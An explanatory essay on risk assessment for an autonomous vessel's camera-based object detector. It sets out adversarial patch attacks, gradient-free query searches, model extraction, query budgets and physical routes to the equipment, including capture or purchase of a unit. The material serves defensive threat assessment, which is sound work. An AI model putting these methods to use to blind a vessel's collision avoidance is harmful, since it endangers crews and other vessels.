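# Can an attacker query an autonomous vessel's perception model? Judging the threat and using the judgement in risk assessment

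## The vessel, its perception model and the assessment of the Bauza

An autonomous vessel is a ship or boat that can carry out some of its functions, such as collision avoidance, without human intervention. Some have a crew on board and automate only a few tasks. Others sail without a crew while people monitor or steer them from a remote operations centre (ROC). Vessels that have to keep clear of other traffic commonly detect what is around them with a perception model, a trained model that turns camera, radar or other sensor data into a list of detected objects. Navigation software then uses that list to decide whether to hold course, turn or stop.

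An attacker can cause models of this kind to make errors. Researchers have known for over a decade that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network produce the wrong output. An attacker can find such changes by trial and error, submitting an input, looking at the output, adjusting the input and trying again. Each input, together with whatever the attacker learns of the output, is a query. A model that an attacker can query repeatedly and learn from is an oracle. With enough queries, an attacker can also build a working copy of the model.

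Anyone with an account can send images to a model behind a public web interface and read its answers. An autonomous vessel's perception model is harder to query because it takes images from the vessel's own camera and sends its results to the vessel's operators. Whether an attack by trial and error is practicable depends on how an attacker could get inputs to the model, how fast, and what output they would see. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) considered this for the Bauza, a small uncrewed vessel operated by their university, Plymouth. They judged such attacks unlikely to succeed while the vessel is at work.

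### IMO's degrees of autonomy

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls the ships that its autonomy code covers maritime autonomous surface ships, or MASS. Before it wrote that code, IMO reviewed its existing treaties to see how they would apply to ships with varying amounts of automation. For the review it distinguished four degrees of autonomy, which IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists:

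- Degree one: seafarers on board operate the ship with the help of automated processes and decision support. Some operations may run unsupervised at times, with the crew ready to take over.
- Degree two: people control the ship from another location, and seafarers on board can take control if necessary.
- Degree three: people control the ship from another location, and there are no seafarers on board.
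- Degree four: the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The marine insurer West P&I points out in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* that these degrees are still used in the industry but have no mandatory status. In May 2026 IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, whose definitions use "modes of operation" instead of the four degrees. A mode of operation is the condition under which the ship's functions run: autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board. In *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, Shahbakhsh (2026) defends the change by arguing that no ship has one degree in any simple way. Its steering might be autonomous while people operate another function remotely, and the arrangement can change during a voyage with traffic, weather or the quality of the link to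 shore.

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory instrument, and IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) gives 2030 as the expected date for adopting a binding version. The Code applies to cargo ships and excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and government ships on non-commercial service, so it can serve as a guide for a small navy boat only by analogy. Its term "fallback state" is still useful. This is a predefined state that a ship enters when it can no longer stay within its planned operating limits, such as stopping to wait for instructions.

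### What an object detector outputs

The perception model on the Bauza is an object detector. An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture; a detector also has to find where in the picture each object is. For every object it finds it returns a class ("vessel", say), a bounding box, which is the rectangle of the image that the object occupies, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, write the output for one object as a vector,

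$$\mathbf{x} = [C_{m,i},\; BB_{m,i},\; Class_{m,i}],$$

where $i$ numbers the detected objects, $m$ numbers the models in a system that has several, $C$ is the confidence score and $BB$ the bounding box.

Most detectors produce many weak candidate detections, so the software discards those that score below a set threshold. The Plymouth team used 0.3, the default in its software. An attacker can therefore hide a ship by pushing its score below 0.3, without making the model classify it as something else. In one of the team's test images, a computed disturbance to the pixels took a boat's score from 0.82 to below the threshold. Rain, waves and awkward light had already reduced another boat's score to 0.57 before anyone altered the image, so an attacker would not have to lower it as far.

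The score also makes an output informative. If a change to the image lowers the boat's score from 0.82 to 0.74, an attacker who can read the score learns that the change brought the boat closer to dropping off the list. From the list alone, the attacker would learn nothing about the change, because the boat is on it both before and after.

### The Bauza and its dropout protection module

The Bauza is a C-Enduro, a type of small uncrewed boat for gathering data at sea on long deployments. ASV Global built it in 2017. According to the University of Plymouth's *Uncrewed Surface Vessel (USV) Bauza*, a tender specification for its refit, the boat is 4.75 metres long, displaces about 1,400 kilograms and cruises at 3 knots, which is walking pace. The Royal Navy owns it and has lent it to the university long term. Its role for the navy is to carry instruments that measure sound, temperature and pressure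 in the water, in support of anti-submarine warfare. In November 2021 the university advertised for a contractor to repair it (Contracts Finder, 2021). The boat had been out of use since 2018, and water had damaged its communications, control and battery systems.

Operators ashore steer the boat through the Starlink satellite network, and satellite links fail, sometimes often and for long periods. An uncrewed boat that loses its link can stop working and drift with the tide and wind, or it can carry on with nobody in control and risk hitting something or running aground. The university's dropout protection module is a program that handles these failures.

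1. The operator switches the module on, usually soon after the boat enters the water. While the link holds, people in the ROC stay in control. The detector runs on the images from the boat's front camera, and the operator's screen shows its boxes and confidence values on top of the video.
2. When the link fails, the module takes control of the boat.
3. If the detector reports nothing in view, the boat continues its mission.
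4. If the detector reports an object, the boat goes into loiter mode and stops travelling until the ROC restores the connection.

Step 4 does not use the object's class, so a buoy and an oil tanker lead to the same response. This makes the module crude but tolerant of false detections, which cause some delay, and the loiter mode serves as a fallback state. A missed detection is the dangerous error because the boat keeps moving towards the undetected object.

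The detector is a version of YOLOv8, an open-source model from Ultralytics. The developers took a pre-trained YOLOv8 and trained it further on images of marine objects, some from the web and some they collected themselves. They kept the trained model and the images private, but anyone can download the architecture. Walter and colleagues found no defences against adversarial attacks in the module, no cleaning of the input images and no second type of sensor to check the camera against.

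They call the arrangement "AI-lite" because the module has full control only during a communications loss, and they place the Bauza between degrees three and four. Shahbakhsh's complaint about degrees applies well here. While the link is up, the Bauza is remotely operated and the module only adds boxes to the operator's video. If the link drops, whether the boat stops depends on a single camera and a threshold of 0.3. The detector's security matters far more when the link is down, and the boat can switch between the two conditions several times a day.

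### Threat models and families of attack

Security assessors start from a threat model, a written account of who might attack a system and how. It records the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and means (time, money, equipment and skill). For the Bauza, the goal might be to make the boat run into something during a dropout, to keep it loitering so that its mission fails, or to obtain a copy of the detector. Knowledge could range from a photograph of the hull to the trained model itself. Access might mean a place on the water in front of the camera, a radio receiver within range, or ten minutes alone with the onboard computer. Whether an attacker can query the model depends on each of these entries, since someone who can open the boat's electronics faces a very different problem from someone watching it through binoculars.

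Assessors commonly sort attacks on trained models into four families:

- In an evasion attack, the attacker alters what the model receives in operation so that it misses or misreads an object.
- In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something false.
- In an extraction attack, the attacker uses the model's outputs to build a copy of it or to recover its internal settings.
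- In an inversion attack, the attacker works backwards from the outputs to the data on which the developers trained the model.

An attack is open-box if the attacker has complete access to the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and closed-box if the attacker has no access to its internals. Many writers call these white-box and black-box attacks. Trial and error is used mainly in closed-box attacks, where the attacker has to rely on the model's outputs. An attack from one family can also help with an attack from another. Walter and colleagues note that a successful extraction attack gives the attacker a copy of the model with all its parameters, and the attacker can then use open-box methods on the copy to prepare an evasion attack on the original.

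### The RED-AI assessment

A red team simulates attacks on a system, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Companies and armed forces have long used red teams to test computer networks. Walter and colleagues knew of no public framework for red teaming the AI on an autonomous vessel, so they wrote RED-AI, a five-stage checklist, and tried it on the Bauza.

1. Scope. The team and the owner agree on objectives, limits, access to the system (including physical access), rules of engagement and what will happen to any vulnerabilities that the team finds.
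2. Information gathering and threat modelling. The team collects public material and internal documents, lists the software and sensors, and finds out who trained the model, when and on what. It also establishes what the model outputs, including whether it gives exact confidence values.
3. Evaluation. The team tests the four families of attack, open-box and closed-box, as far as each is relevant. It then works through scenarios, weighing how easy each attack would be against what the attacker would gain.
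4. Reporting and mitigation. The owner receives the findings, the suggested defences and a list of anything the team could not evaluate properly.
5. Validation and retesting. The owner makes changes, and the team checks them and repeats the exercise periodically as new attacks appear.

The assessment took place in Plymouth Sound, during a NATO exercise in Portugal and in a university laboratory for ship electronics. Working at sea mattered to the team because an earlier paper from the group, *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023), had examined attacks on such vessels in situ and found that both attacks and defences often behave differently outside the laboratory. Some trials were too dangerous for a 1,400-kilogram boat in a busy port, so the team fitted the identical detector to a much smaller craft, the Yellow Tin, and kept the throttle under manual control. The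 team ran a poisoned detector on this craft on the water, and it failed to report a vessel that displayed a particular flag.

Querying got no such trial.

### The verdict on querying

Walter and colleagues use the term "stealing attacks" for extraction, inversion and related attempts to learn about a model or its training data. Such attacks usually require prolonged access to a model's inputs and outputs, and the researchers associate them with models that companies offer to the public as a service. They call success against the Bauza in operation "doubtful", for reasons that concern the model's outputs, its inputs and the attacker's reward.

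Only the operators in the ROC can see the detector's labels, and nobody publishes them. An attacker who cannot see the labels learns nothing from querying the model.

Supplying the inputs is also difficult. Walter and colleagues write that sending a high number of queries to the vessel in operation is "unlikely to be practicable". An attacker would probably need access to the boat's internal electronics, or to be physically on board, to get data to the detector in a form suited to querying. The developers' images are also private, so an attacker would have trouble assembling realistic queries, although the researchers acknowledge that others have managed with synthetic data. Together, these obstacles are what they mean by the difficulty of using the vessel as an oracle.

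The detector was cheap to train and its training images contain nothing sensitive, so an attacker would gain little from stealing it except a copy to use in preparing open-box attacks. Walter and colleagues consider this the most likely motive.

These reasons differ in strength. The point about reward is solid for an attacker who wants intellectual property, but much weaker for one who wants the boat to hit something, because that attacker values the copy for what it makes possible afterwards. The team itself recorded gaps in the secrecy of the outputs. While the link is up, the boat transmits labels and probabilities to the ROC, and an eavesdropper who could intercept and decode the signal would have them. While the link is down, the detector's output feeds the computer that steers the boat, so the boat's movements can reveal what the detector reported. The argument about the number of queries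 is plausible, but Walter and colleagues do not estimate how many an attack would need or how many the boat could be made to process in an hour.

They say openly that they evaluated the risk but tested none of the methods, because they judged that the attacks would require too many assumptions about access. This is a legitimate use of their framework, in which assessors tailor the checklist and use the threat model to decide where to focus. With limited time at sea, the team had good reason to use it on poisoning. But the result is a reasoned judgement, so it is weaker evidence than the sea trial of the poisoned detector, where the team could watch the attack work.

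The verdict is also limited to the vessel "whilst in operation" and to the prototype as it stood in 2023. A boat spends much of its time on a trailer, at a quay or in a shed, and Walter and colleagues single out transport and storage when they recommend physical security against another type of attack. In August 2025 Marine Technology News reported a contract to install VOYAGER AI, a commercial navigation system from Robosys Automation, on the Bauza. The system includes radar and collision avoidance, according to the University of Plymouth's *Marine autonomy USV Bauza*. New sensors and software change the inputs and outputs, and perhaps who can see them. RED-AI has a retesting stage for such changes.

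To make the attacks harder still, the researchers suggest restricting outputs to the ROC, rounding or withholding the confidence scores, combining several models that make different errors, and adding noise to the outputs in borderline cases. Withholding the scores would be a drawback on this boat, because the display shows them to help the operator judge what the camera has picked up.

### The team's own queries

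A complication comes from the same paper, in which Walter and colleagues also made adversarial patches, printed or displayed patterns designed to make a detector miss or misread what is in front of it. They used evolutionary search, a closed-box method that generates candidate patterns, keeps those that lower the detector's confidence, varies them and repeats. Each candidate the search scores is a query. In the published example, the team digitally pasted the resulting patch onto the wheelhouse of a boat in a photograph, and the detector no longer detected the boat. This was the boat in the rain, which had an initial score of 0.57.

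So a query-based attack did succeed against the Bauza's type of detector, in software and with the researchers holding the model. They did not need to use the vessel as an oracle because they could query a copy as fast as a computer would run it and see every score. None of the obstacles in the verdict applied to them. An outsider would first have to steal the model, or train or download a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target. Walter and colleagues do not think this would be very difficult. They rank patches among the most likely attacks on the boat, partly because a patch made against one detector often works against another, so the attacker may not need access to the original.

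The two judgements are compatible only if one distinguishes querying a vessel from querying a model. Querying a vessel at sea may be close to impossible even when an attacker can query the model undisturbed in an office. An assessor who listed querying as "unlikely" in a table of threats, without saying which kind was meant, would understate the danger from patches.

In their 2025 follow-up, which used data from the Bauza, Walter and colleagues built a system that checks camera, radar and ship-identification signals against one another. They excluded privacy and model-stealing methods as "less relevant to this particular application". They again prepared attacks by running a closed-box evolutionary search against their own models. Nobody in either paper tried to learn about the detector through the boat.

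## How query-based attacks work and how many queries they need

The Plymouth team ran about 2,000 candidate patterns through the detector to produce its patch. Reported query counts for other published attacks on detectors range from a few hundred to more than a hundred thousand. The counts vary partly because the attacks differ in method and goal, and partly because the researchers chose to count different things.

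### The query loop

Nearly all of these attacks repeat the same steps:

1. Propose. The attacker makes a candidate input, usually by changing the best one so far.
2. Observe. The attacker submits the candidate and records the output, which may include scores and boxes or only a label.
3. Keep or discard. If the output has moved in the desired direction, the candidate becomes the new starting point. Otherwise the attacker drops it.
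4. Repeat, until the attack succeeds or the query budget runs out. The budget is the number of queries that the attacker can afford.

The candidates in the loop can also be written instructions for editing a photograph, as in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026). A language model suggests an edit, such as different weather or another background, and an image editor carries it out. The target model scores the result, and the program keeps combinations of edits that bring the model closer to a mistake. The researchers allowed 100 queries per photograph and tested the attack on image classifiers, which are easier to fool than detectors.

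### What the attacker minimises

An attacker who wants to hide a boat looks for a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; c(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon .$$

Here $c$ is the detector's confidence score for the boat and $\epsilon$ is the limit on the change. The limit applies to the largest change to any one pixel value when $p=\infty$, the overall size of the change when $p=2$, and the number of values altered when $p=0$. A patch may completely change the pixels it covers, so the limit is on its area instead.

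A detector can put several boxes on one boat, so $c$ needs a definition. Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ColorFD*, hid aircraft in overhead photographs and used the highest score among the boxes that have the right class and roughly the right position:

$$c(x)=\max_j\{\,s_j : class_j=class^*,\ \mathrm{IoU}(b_j,b^*)\ge 0.3\,\}.$$

The starred terms are the aircraft's true class and box. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If no box qualifies, $c$ is zero and the aircraft has disappeared from the model's output.

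Studies differ on how far the score must fall for an attack to count as a success. Guo and colleagues use a detection threshold of 0.3, as the Plymouth team did. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) requires a fall of at least 0.25, to a score of 0.10 or less. An attack that lowered a boat's score to 0.2 would fail by that rule, even though the boat would already have dropped off the Bauza's list. The paper's success rates may therefore somewhat understate how often such attacks would work on the Bauza.

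### Estimating the gradient

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest, so the attacker wants to move the opposite way. With the model's parameters an attacker can calculate it directly. Without them, the attacker can estimate it by nudging the input and watching the score. The simplest estimate uses finite differences:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{c(x+h\,e_i)-c(x-h\,e_i)}{2h},$$

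where $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ changes only the $i$-th pixel value. This takes two queries for every value. A colour patch of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so one full estimate would cost 393,216 queries, and the attacker needs a new estimate after every step. ZOO, an attack from 2017, showed that estimates of this kind could fool classifiers. Most later work has tried to make them cheaper.

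Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the pixels at once in random directions:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c(x+\sigma u_i)\,u_i .$$

Each $u_i$ is a random pattern and $\sigma$ sets its strength. Patterns that produced high scores get more weight, so the sum points roughly towards higher scores. An estimate takes $n$ queries however many pixels the image has, although it is noisy when $n$ is small.

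In *Patch of Invisibility*, Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023) reduced the search further by using an image generator that turns 128 numbers into a picture and searching over those numbers instead of the 196,608 pixel values. The resulting patches also look more like ordinary pictures. MohajerAnsari and colleagues searched over the pixels and the patch's position. Their program learns which positions lower the score most and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls.

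### Random and evolutionary search

An attacker can also do without a gradient. Square Attack, from 2020, recolours randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps each change that helps. Evolutionary search works with a whole population of candidates. In the version that Guo and colleagues used, differential evolution, the program builds a new candidate from existing ones:

$$v_i=x_{r1}+F\,(x_{best}-x_i)+F\,(x_{r2}-x_{r3}).$$

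The candidate $x_i$ is the parent, $x_{best}$ is the best candidate so far, the other three are chosen at random, and $F$ scales the steps. The program mixes $v_i$ with the parent, scores the mixture, and keeps the mixture or the parent, whichever gives the lower confidence.

Each candidate gave the position and colour of four plain squares per aircraft. The search alone hid between 71 and 95 per cent of the aircraft, depending on the detector. Guo and colleagues also tried first sliding coloured squares over each aircraft to find sensitive areas. On one YOLO model this raised success from 71 to 80 per cent but took many more queries. They report that results vary from run to run and that some images needed several attempts, so the query count for a single run can understate how many an attacker will need.

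### Searching with labels alone

Sometimes the attacker sees only the decision, "object" or "no object". This hard-label feedback hides the small improvements on which the other searches rely.

The usual solution is to start from the other side. The attacker takes an input that the model already gets wrong, perhaps because it is heavily distorted, and moves it towards the original image for as long as the wrong answer lasts. The answer flips at the decision boundary. For a direction $d$, the distance from the original image to the boundary is

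$$r(d)=\min\Big\{r>0:\;F\Big(x+r\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}\Big)\neq y\Big\},$$

where $F$ gives the model's label and $y$ is the correct one. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest $r(d)$, since that gives the least visible change. Measuring one distance by repeated halving takes about ten queries for a precision of one part in a thousand. Boundary Attack (2018) wandered along the boundary at random, and HopSkipJump (2019) used the labels of nearby points to estimate which way the boundary faces. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) is a recent attempt to reduce the cost with the same feedback, a single label per query.

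According to *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), an attacker who sees only a classifier's labels generally needs 10,000 to 50,000 queries to force one particular wrong label. In the paper's test, an existing attack needed 10,522 queries on average. Starting from a pattern prepared on another model cut the average to 2,350, and half the images needed no more than 12. An attacker who can prepare this way may therefore need very few queries to the real target.

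There is less evidence for detectors. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) describes an attack that can work from the label and box alone. The attack covers parts of the image to find a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the detection, then disturbs those pixels. With a tight limit on visible change, it removed the detection in roughly 30 per cent of images, compared with 10 per cent for random noise around the edge of the box. Finding the pixels takes about 2,125 queries per image. In 62 per cent of cases, some of these pixels lay outside the box, so the detection depended partly on the background, which at sea is moving water.

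### Counting the Plymouth searches

The cost of an evolutionary search is easy to work out from its settings:

$$N = P\times G\times V,$$

where $P$ is the number of candidates in a generation, $G$ the number of generations and $V$ the number of images on which the detector scores each candidate.

For the 2023 patch, Walter and colleagues ran 100 generations of 20 candidate patterns. After scoring each generation, the program made 20 new patterns by mixing and randomly altering existing ones, mainly the more successful. With one photograph per candidate, this takes $20\times100\times1=2{,}000$ queries.

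That number is only a rough guide to scale. The paper shows one example of a hidden boat and reports no success rate, and the search may have found a working pattern long before the hundredth generation. The search was also easier because the boat's score was already low at the start. When the team restricted an attack to 50 pixels of the boat's high-resolution camera image, the attack had limited success.

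In their 2025 experiment, Walter and colleagues altered images of the radar and ship-identification displays until the models reported contacts that did not exist. For each scenario they used 50 candidates per generation and drew the number of generations at random between 50 and 500, which gives an upper limit of 2,500 to 25,000 queries. Some searches presumably ended sooner, because the settings also include a threshold of 30 for lack of improvement. If the draws were uniform, the limit averaged 13,750 queries per scenario, or about 1.4 million across the 100 scenarios. That is an ordinary amount of work for a computer running the model locally.

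### Reading the published counts

Some recent papers report far smaller numbers. Navaratnarajah and colleagues ran several attacks on YOLOv11, a later model in the same family as the Bauza's detector, using photographs with a single detected object. Square Attack removed the detection after 274 queries on average, but it succeeded on only 27.7 per cent of the images.

The average must leave out failed attacks. Each attack could run for 3,500 iterations, so if the 72.3 per cent that failed were counted at that limit, they alone would push the average above 2,500. If each iteration uses one query, an attacker who tries image after image uses about 2,600 queries per image, including failures, or about 9,400 per hidden object. For Sparse-RS, which makes strong changes to at most 0.5 per cent of the pixel values, the published figures are 432 queries and 76.9 per cent success. The same calculation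 gives about 1,500 queries per hidden object.

Both ways of averaging are common. Song and colleagues count only the images on which the attack succeeded, while *STROKE* (2026), a paper on classifiers, counts a failed attack as the full budget of 5,000 or 10,000 queries. An assessor who copies an average into a risk assessment should check which method was used.

The paper by MohajerAnsari and colleagues gives inconsistent query counts for its patch attack, which succeeded on 77.5 per cent of images against YOLOv5. One table gives the median for YOLOv5 as 1,079 queries, while another table and the text give 49. For Faster R-CNN, an older type of detector, the two tables give 177 and 8. Each larger number is exactly 22 times the smaller, plus one. The smaller numbers almost certainly count rounds of the search, each testing 22 candidates, and the extra query is probably the first look at the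 unaltered image. The larger numbers are therefore the ones to use. For YOLOS, a detector with a newer design, both tables give 290, and it is unclear whether that counts queries or rounds.

The same paper shows that an attacker can use fewer queries by making the patch larger and therefore more visible. A fixed patch covering about 15 per cent of the image, compared with about 8 per cent for the adaptive patch, needed a median of 133 queries on YOLOv5 and still succeeded 71.1 per cent of the time.

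The difficulty of an attack also depends on its goal. In tests by Navaratnarajah and colleagues, Square Attack created a false detection on 79.2 per cent of images, after 107 queries on average, but removed a real detection on only 27.7 per cent. Creating a false detection, the less dangerous attack for the Bauza, is therefore easier than removing a real one.

### Why a reusable patch costs more

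Most of these counts are for fooling a model on one image. The attack can exploit whatever is peculiar to that image, such as the light on the hull or the angle of the mast, and may stop working when the boat turns. An attacker who wants a patch to hide a boat as it moves has to lower the average score over many views:

$$\min_{P}\;\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}c\big(A(P,x_v,l_v,t_v)\big).$$

The function $A$ pastes the patch $P$ into image $x_v$ at position $l_v$, with rotation and scaling $t_v$. Walter and colleagues (2023) give an objective of this kind, as does *BB-Patch* (2024), which estimates the gradient for a patch from queries. Each candidate now requires $V$ queries instead of one. In the search by Lapid and colleagues, the detector scores each candidate on a whole set of images before the program takes a step.

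MohajerAnsari and colleagues say that patch took up to 110,000 queries. The patch lowered Tiny-YOLOv3's average precision, a measure that combines missed and false detections, by 43 percentage points to 23 per cent. The number of queries is less surprising when compared with the Plymouth search, because scoring 2,000 candidates on 55 images each would also take 110,000 queries.

| Attack | Detector | Queries | Result |
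|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for one image, Walter and colleagues, 2023 | YOLOv8 | about 2,000 | one published example |
| Square Attack, run by Navaratnarajah and colleagues | YOLOv11 | 274, successes only | 27.7% of images |
| Sparse-RS, run by Navaratnarajah and colleagues | YOLOv11 | 432, apparently successes only | 76.9% of images |
| Patch for one image, MohajerAnsari and colleagues | YOLOv5 | 1,079 (median) | 77.5% of images |
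| Patch for one image, MohajerAnsari and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 177 (median) | 89.7% of images |
| Reusable patch, Lapid and colleagues | Tiny-YOLOv3 | up to 110,000 | average precision down to 23% |

MohajerAnsari and colleagues say their attack needs over a thousand times fewer queries than the reusable patch. That comparison uses a count of 49 queries for their attack. With 1,079 queries, the factor is about a hundred. Although their patch is made for a single image, they printed one designed for a bottle and photographed it on other bottles from about half a metre away. For one of these, YOLOv5 still detected a bottle with a score of 0.81, but drew the box in the wrong place.

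### Why detectors are harder to fool than classifiers

*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports that Square Attack succeeded on 99.8 per cent of images against ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, with an average of 401 queries. The 27.7 per cent against YOLOv11 came from a test with a different limit on how much the image could be changed, so the gap between the two figures is not an exact measure of the difference between classifiers and detectors, although there are good reasons to expect one.

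A classifier has to choose some label, so an attacker succeeds as soon as any wrong label scores higher than the right one. To hide a boat from a detector, the attacker has to push the score of every box on the boat below the threshold. Detectors typically propose many overlapping boxes and keep only the highest-scoring one in each group, a step called non-maximum suppression. If the attacker suppresses that box, another can take its place, and the attacker never sees the scores of the discarded boxes. Changing the boat's label instead would not work against the Bauza, which stops for any detected object.

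The threshold affects how often attacks succeed. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), attacks on the detector YOLO11s succeeded 67.2 per cent of the time at a threshold of 0.1 and 83.8 per cent at 0.7. An operator could therefore lower the threshold to make objects harder to hide, but this would also make false contacts easier to create.

Attack success also depends on the type of detector. Navaratnarajah and colleagues found RT-DETR, which uses the newer transformer design, the most robust of the three detectors they tested. MohajerAnsari and colleagues had their lowest success rate, 59.1 per cent, on the transformer-based YOLOS. The Bauza's detector belongs to the older and more easily fooled YOLO family. Success rates measured on classifiers would overstate the danger to it, and those measured on transformer-based detectors would probably understate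 it.

### Copying a model by querying it

In an extraction attack, the queries produce training data. The attacker sends images to the target model and stores each one with the model's output. After $B$ queries this gives a training set, which *HODA* (2021) writes as

$$X_s=\{(x_i,\,f_t(x_i))\}_{i=1}^{B},$$

where $f_t$ is the target. The attacker then trains a surrogate model to reproduce those outputs. *HODA* uses the term "reconnaissance" for copying a model to prepare another attack, the motive that Walter and colleagues consider most likely for the Bauza. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, explains the appeal: the attacker can study the copy offline, free of the original's access controls and usage limits.

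Extraction means copying a model by querying it, unlike taking the model file, which requires no queries. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) makes this distinction and adds that a few hundred queries may be enough to copy a simple, smooth function, while complicated ones generally need many more. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) emphasises that the choice of queries also matters, because some images reveal much more about the model than others.

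Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) measured how many queries an attack on an object detector needs in *MEAOD*. They assumed that the attacker can read the detector's bounding boxes, classes and confidence scores, knows which classes it recognises, and has many relevant images.

1. The attacker queries the target with a first batch of images and trains a rough surrogate on the outputs.
2. The surrogate shows on which of the remaining images it is least certain about the class or position of objects. The attacker queries those next and trains again, several times over.
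3. For classes that remain rare, the attacker adds images from the web.
4. The target misses some objects, which would leave errors in the training data. The attacker runs the surrogate on each image at several sizes and adds the objects that it finds consistently.

With 10,000 queries, the surrogates reached 65 to 85 per cent of the target's accuracy, measured by mAP@50, which counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. Choosing the same number of images at random gave 55 to 72 per cent, so most of the result came from having enough relevant images. Knowing the target's architecture made little difference. In a separate test with budgets of up to 25,000 queries, the surrogate's accuracy levelled off at about 86 per cent of the target's.

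Detectors are harder to copy than classifiers in one respect. A classifier labels anything it receives, so attackers can extract some classifiers with artificial images. A detector usually returns nothing for an image unlike its training data, so the attacker learns little from the query. To copy the Bauza's detector, an attacker would need real pictures of marine traffic, which are not scarce. Li and colleagues also found that copying only the most common classes gives better accuracy, and an attacker interested in the Bauza might need only one or two classes.

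These percentages measure how well the copy finds objects in ordinary pictures. They don't measure whether it makes the same mistakes as the original, which an attacker needs when preparing a patch. Li and colleagues say that surrogates trained this way do not learn enough about the target's decision boundary, and they use this to explain why watermarks, hidden marks that let an owner recognise a stolen model, would not carry over to the copy. The same weakness could make a patch designed on the copy less reliable against the original, but they did not test this. The figure of 10,000 queries is therefore a reasonable estimate for producing a working detector, but only a guess for producing a useful attack tool.

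### What the counts assume

All the searches described here ran on digital images. The program wrote pixel values straight into the model's input, so even a change of a few shades of grey reached the model exactly. Through a camera, such small changes would be hard to distinguish from changes in focus and light. When Guo and colleagues attached coloured paper squares to model aircraft, the colours and positions differed slightly from the design. The detector still missed the aircraft, but the camera was fixed and the design was already finished. To run the search itself through a camera, an attacker would have to present thousands of unfinished designs accurately enough to compare them. Extraction is less demanding in this respect, since ordinary scenes can serve as queries if the attacker can match each image to its output.

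Also, most of the query counts are for attacks in which the model returns its scores. If the attacker cannot see the scores, the figures for label-only attacks are the better guide. An observer who could see only whether the boat stopped would have even less information, because stopping does not show which object the detector reported or where.

Testing on a still image reduces the number of queries needed, because any difference in score between two candidate patches placed in the same photograph is due to the patches. On moving water, the score also varies from frame to frame. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the attacker wants to recognise an improvement of 0.01. If the attacker averages $n$ independent frames for each candidate, the standard error of the difference is $0.05\sqrt{2/n}$. It takes 50 frames per candidate to reduce that error to 0.01, which is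 still as large as the improvement. At 50 frames per candidate, the 2,000 queries used for the Plymouth patch would become 100,000.

Finally, the researchers could query as often as they liked. Online services often limit the number of queries, and some look for series of similar queries, which an attacker's search produces. The detection system in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) recognised attacks after an average of 20 queries for one set of images and 45 for another. The Bauza's module has no such system, but querying the boat at sea would require time and equipment, and someone might notice the attacker.

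## Physical access: how an attacker could put inputs to the model

To get inputs to a vessel's detector, an attacker has to put something in front of its camera, change the images on their way to the detector, or obtain the equipment and run it somewhere else. There are five practical routes:

| Route | What the attacker controls | How long access lasts | Who could plausibly have it |
|---|---|---|---|
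| Objects staged in the camera's view | the scene, but not the exact pixels | as long as the attacker can stay in view | anyone with a boat |
| Data altered on the onboard network | every pixel | until someone finds the intrusion | a skilled intruder, an insider, a supplier |
| Access in harbour, storage or transport | the scene under steady conditions, or every pixel if the attacker can reach the electronics | minutes to months | staff, contractors, hauliers, thieves |
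| A captured or lost vessel | the same, with time to take the equipment apart | hours, or permanently | navies, coastguards, whoever finds it |
| A lawfully bought unit of the same product | the same | permanently | any customer |

### The vessel in operation and the copy on a bench

An attacker who stages objects at sea or breaks into the onboard network is querying a vessel in operation. The number of queries is limited because the boat keeps moving and its operators may be watching. An attacker who captures or buys a unit has a bench copy, which is a working unit or model that the attacker can run undisturbed. A boat stored in a shed can also serve as a bench copy if the attacker can switch on its computer and work without being interrupted.

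The Plymouth judgement applies only while the vessel is operating. Most of the reasons Walter and colleagues gave for it no longer hold if an attacker has the boat's computer on a test bench. They note that someone with physical access to the computer could read the labels, even during a dropout. Only the processor's speed and the attacker's patience limit the number of queries, and anyone who has captured the boat already has its internal electronics. The attacker would still face a shortage of suitable images, but this is a minor obstacle.

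The verdict therefore includes no estimate of how hard it would be to query a bench copy. The main difficulty for an attacker is getting a bench copy, which is fairly easy to query once they have it.

### Objects staged in the camera's view

Anyone with a boat can put an object in front of an uncrewed vessel's camera. The Bauza cruises at 3 knots, so almost any motorboat could keep ahead of it and show it one object after another. The attacker needs no access to the electronics, but has little control over the exact pixels that reach the detector, because these also depend on distance, angle, light and the state of the lens.

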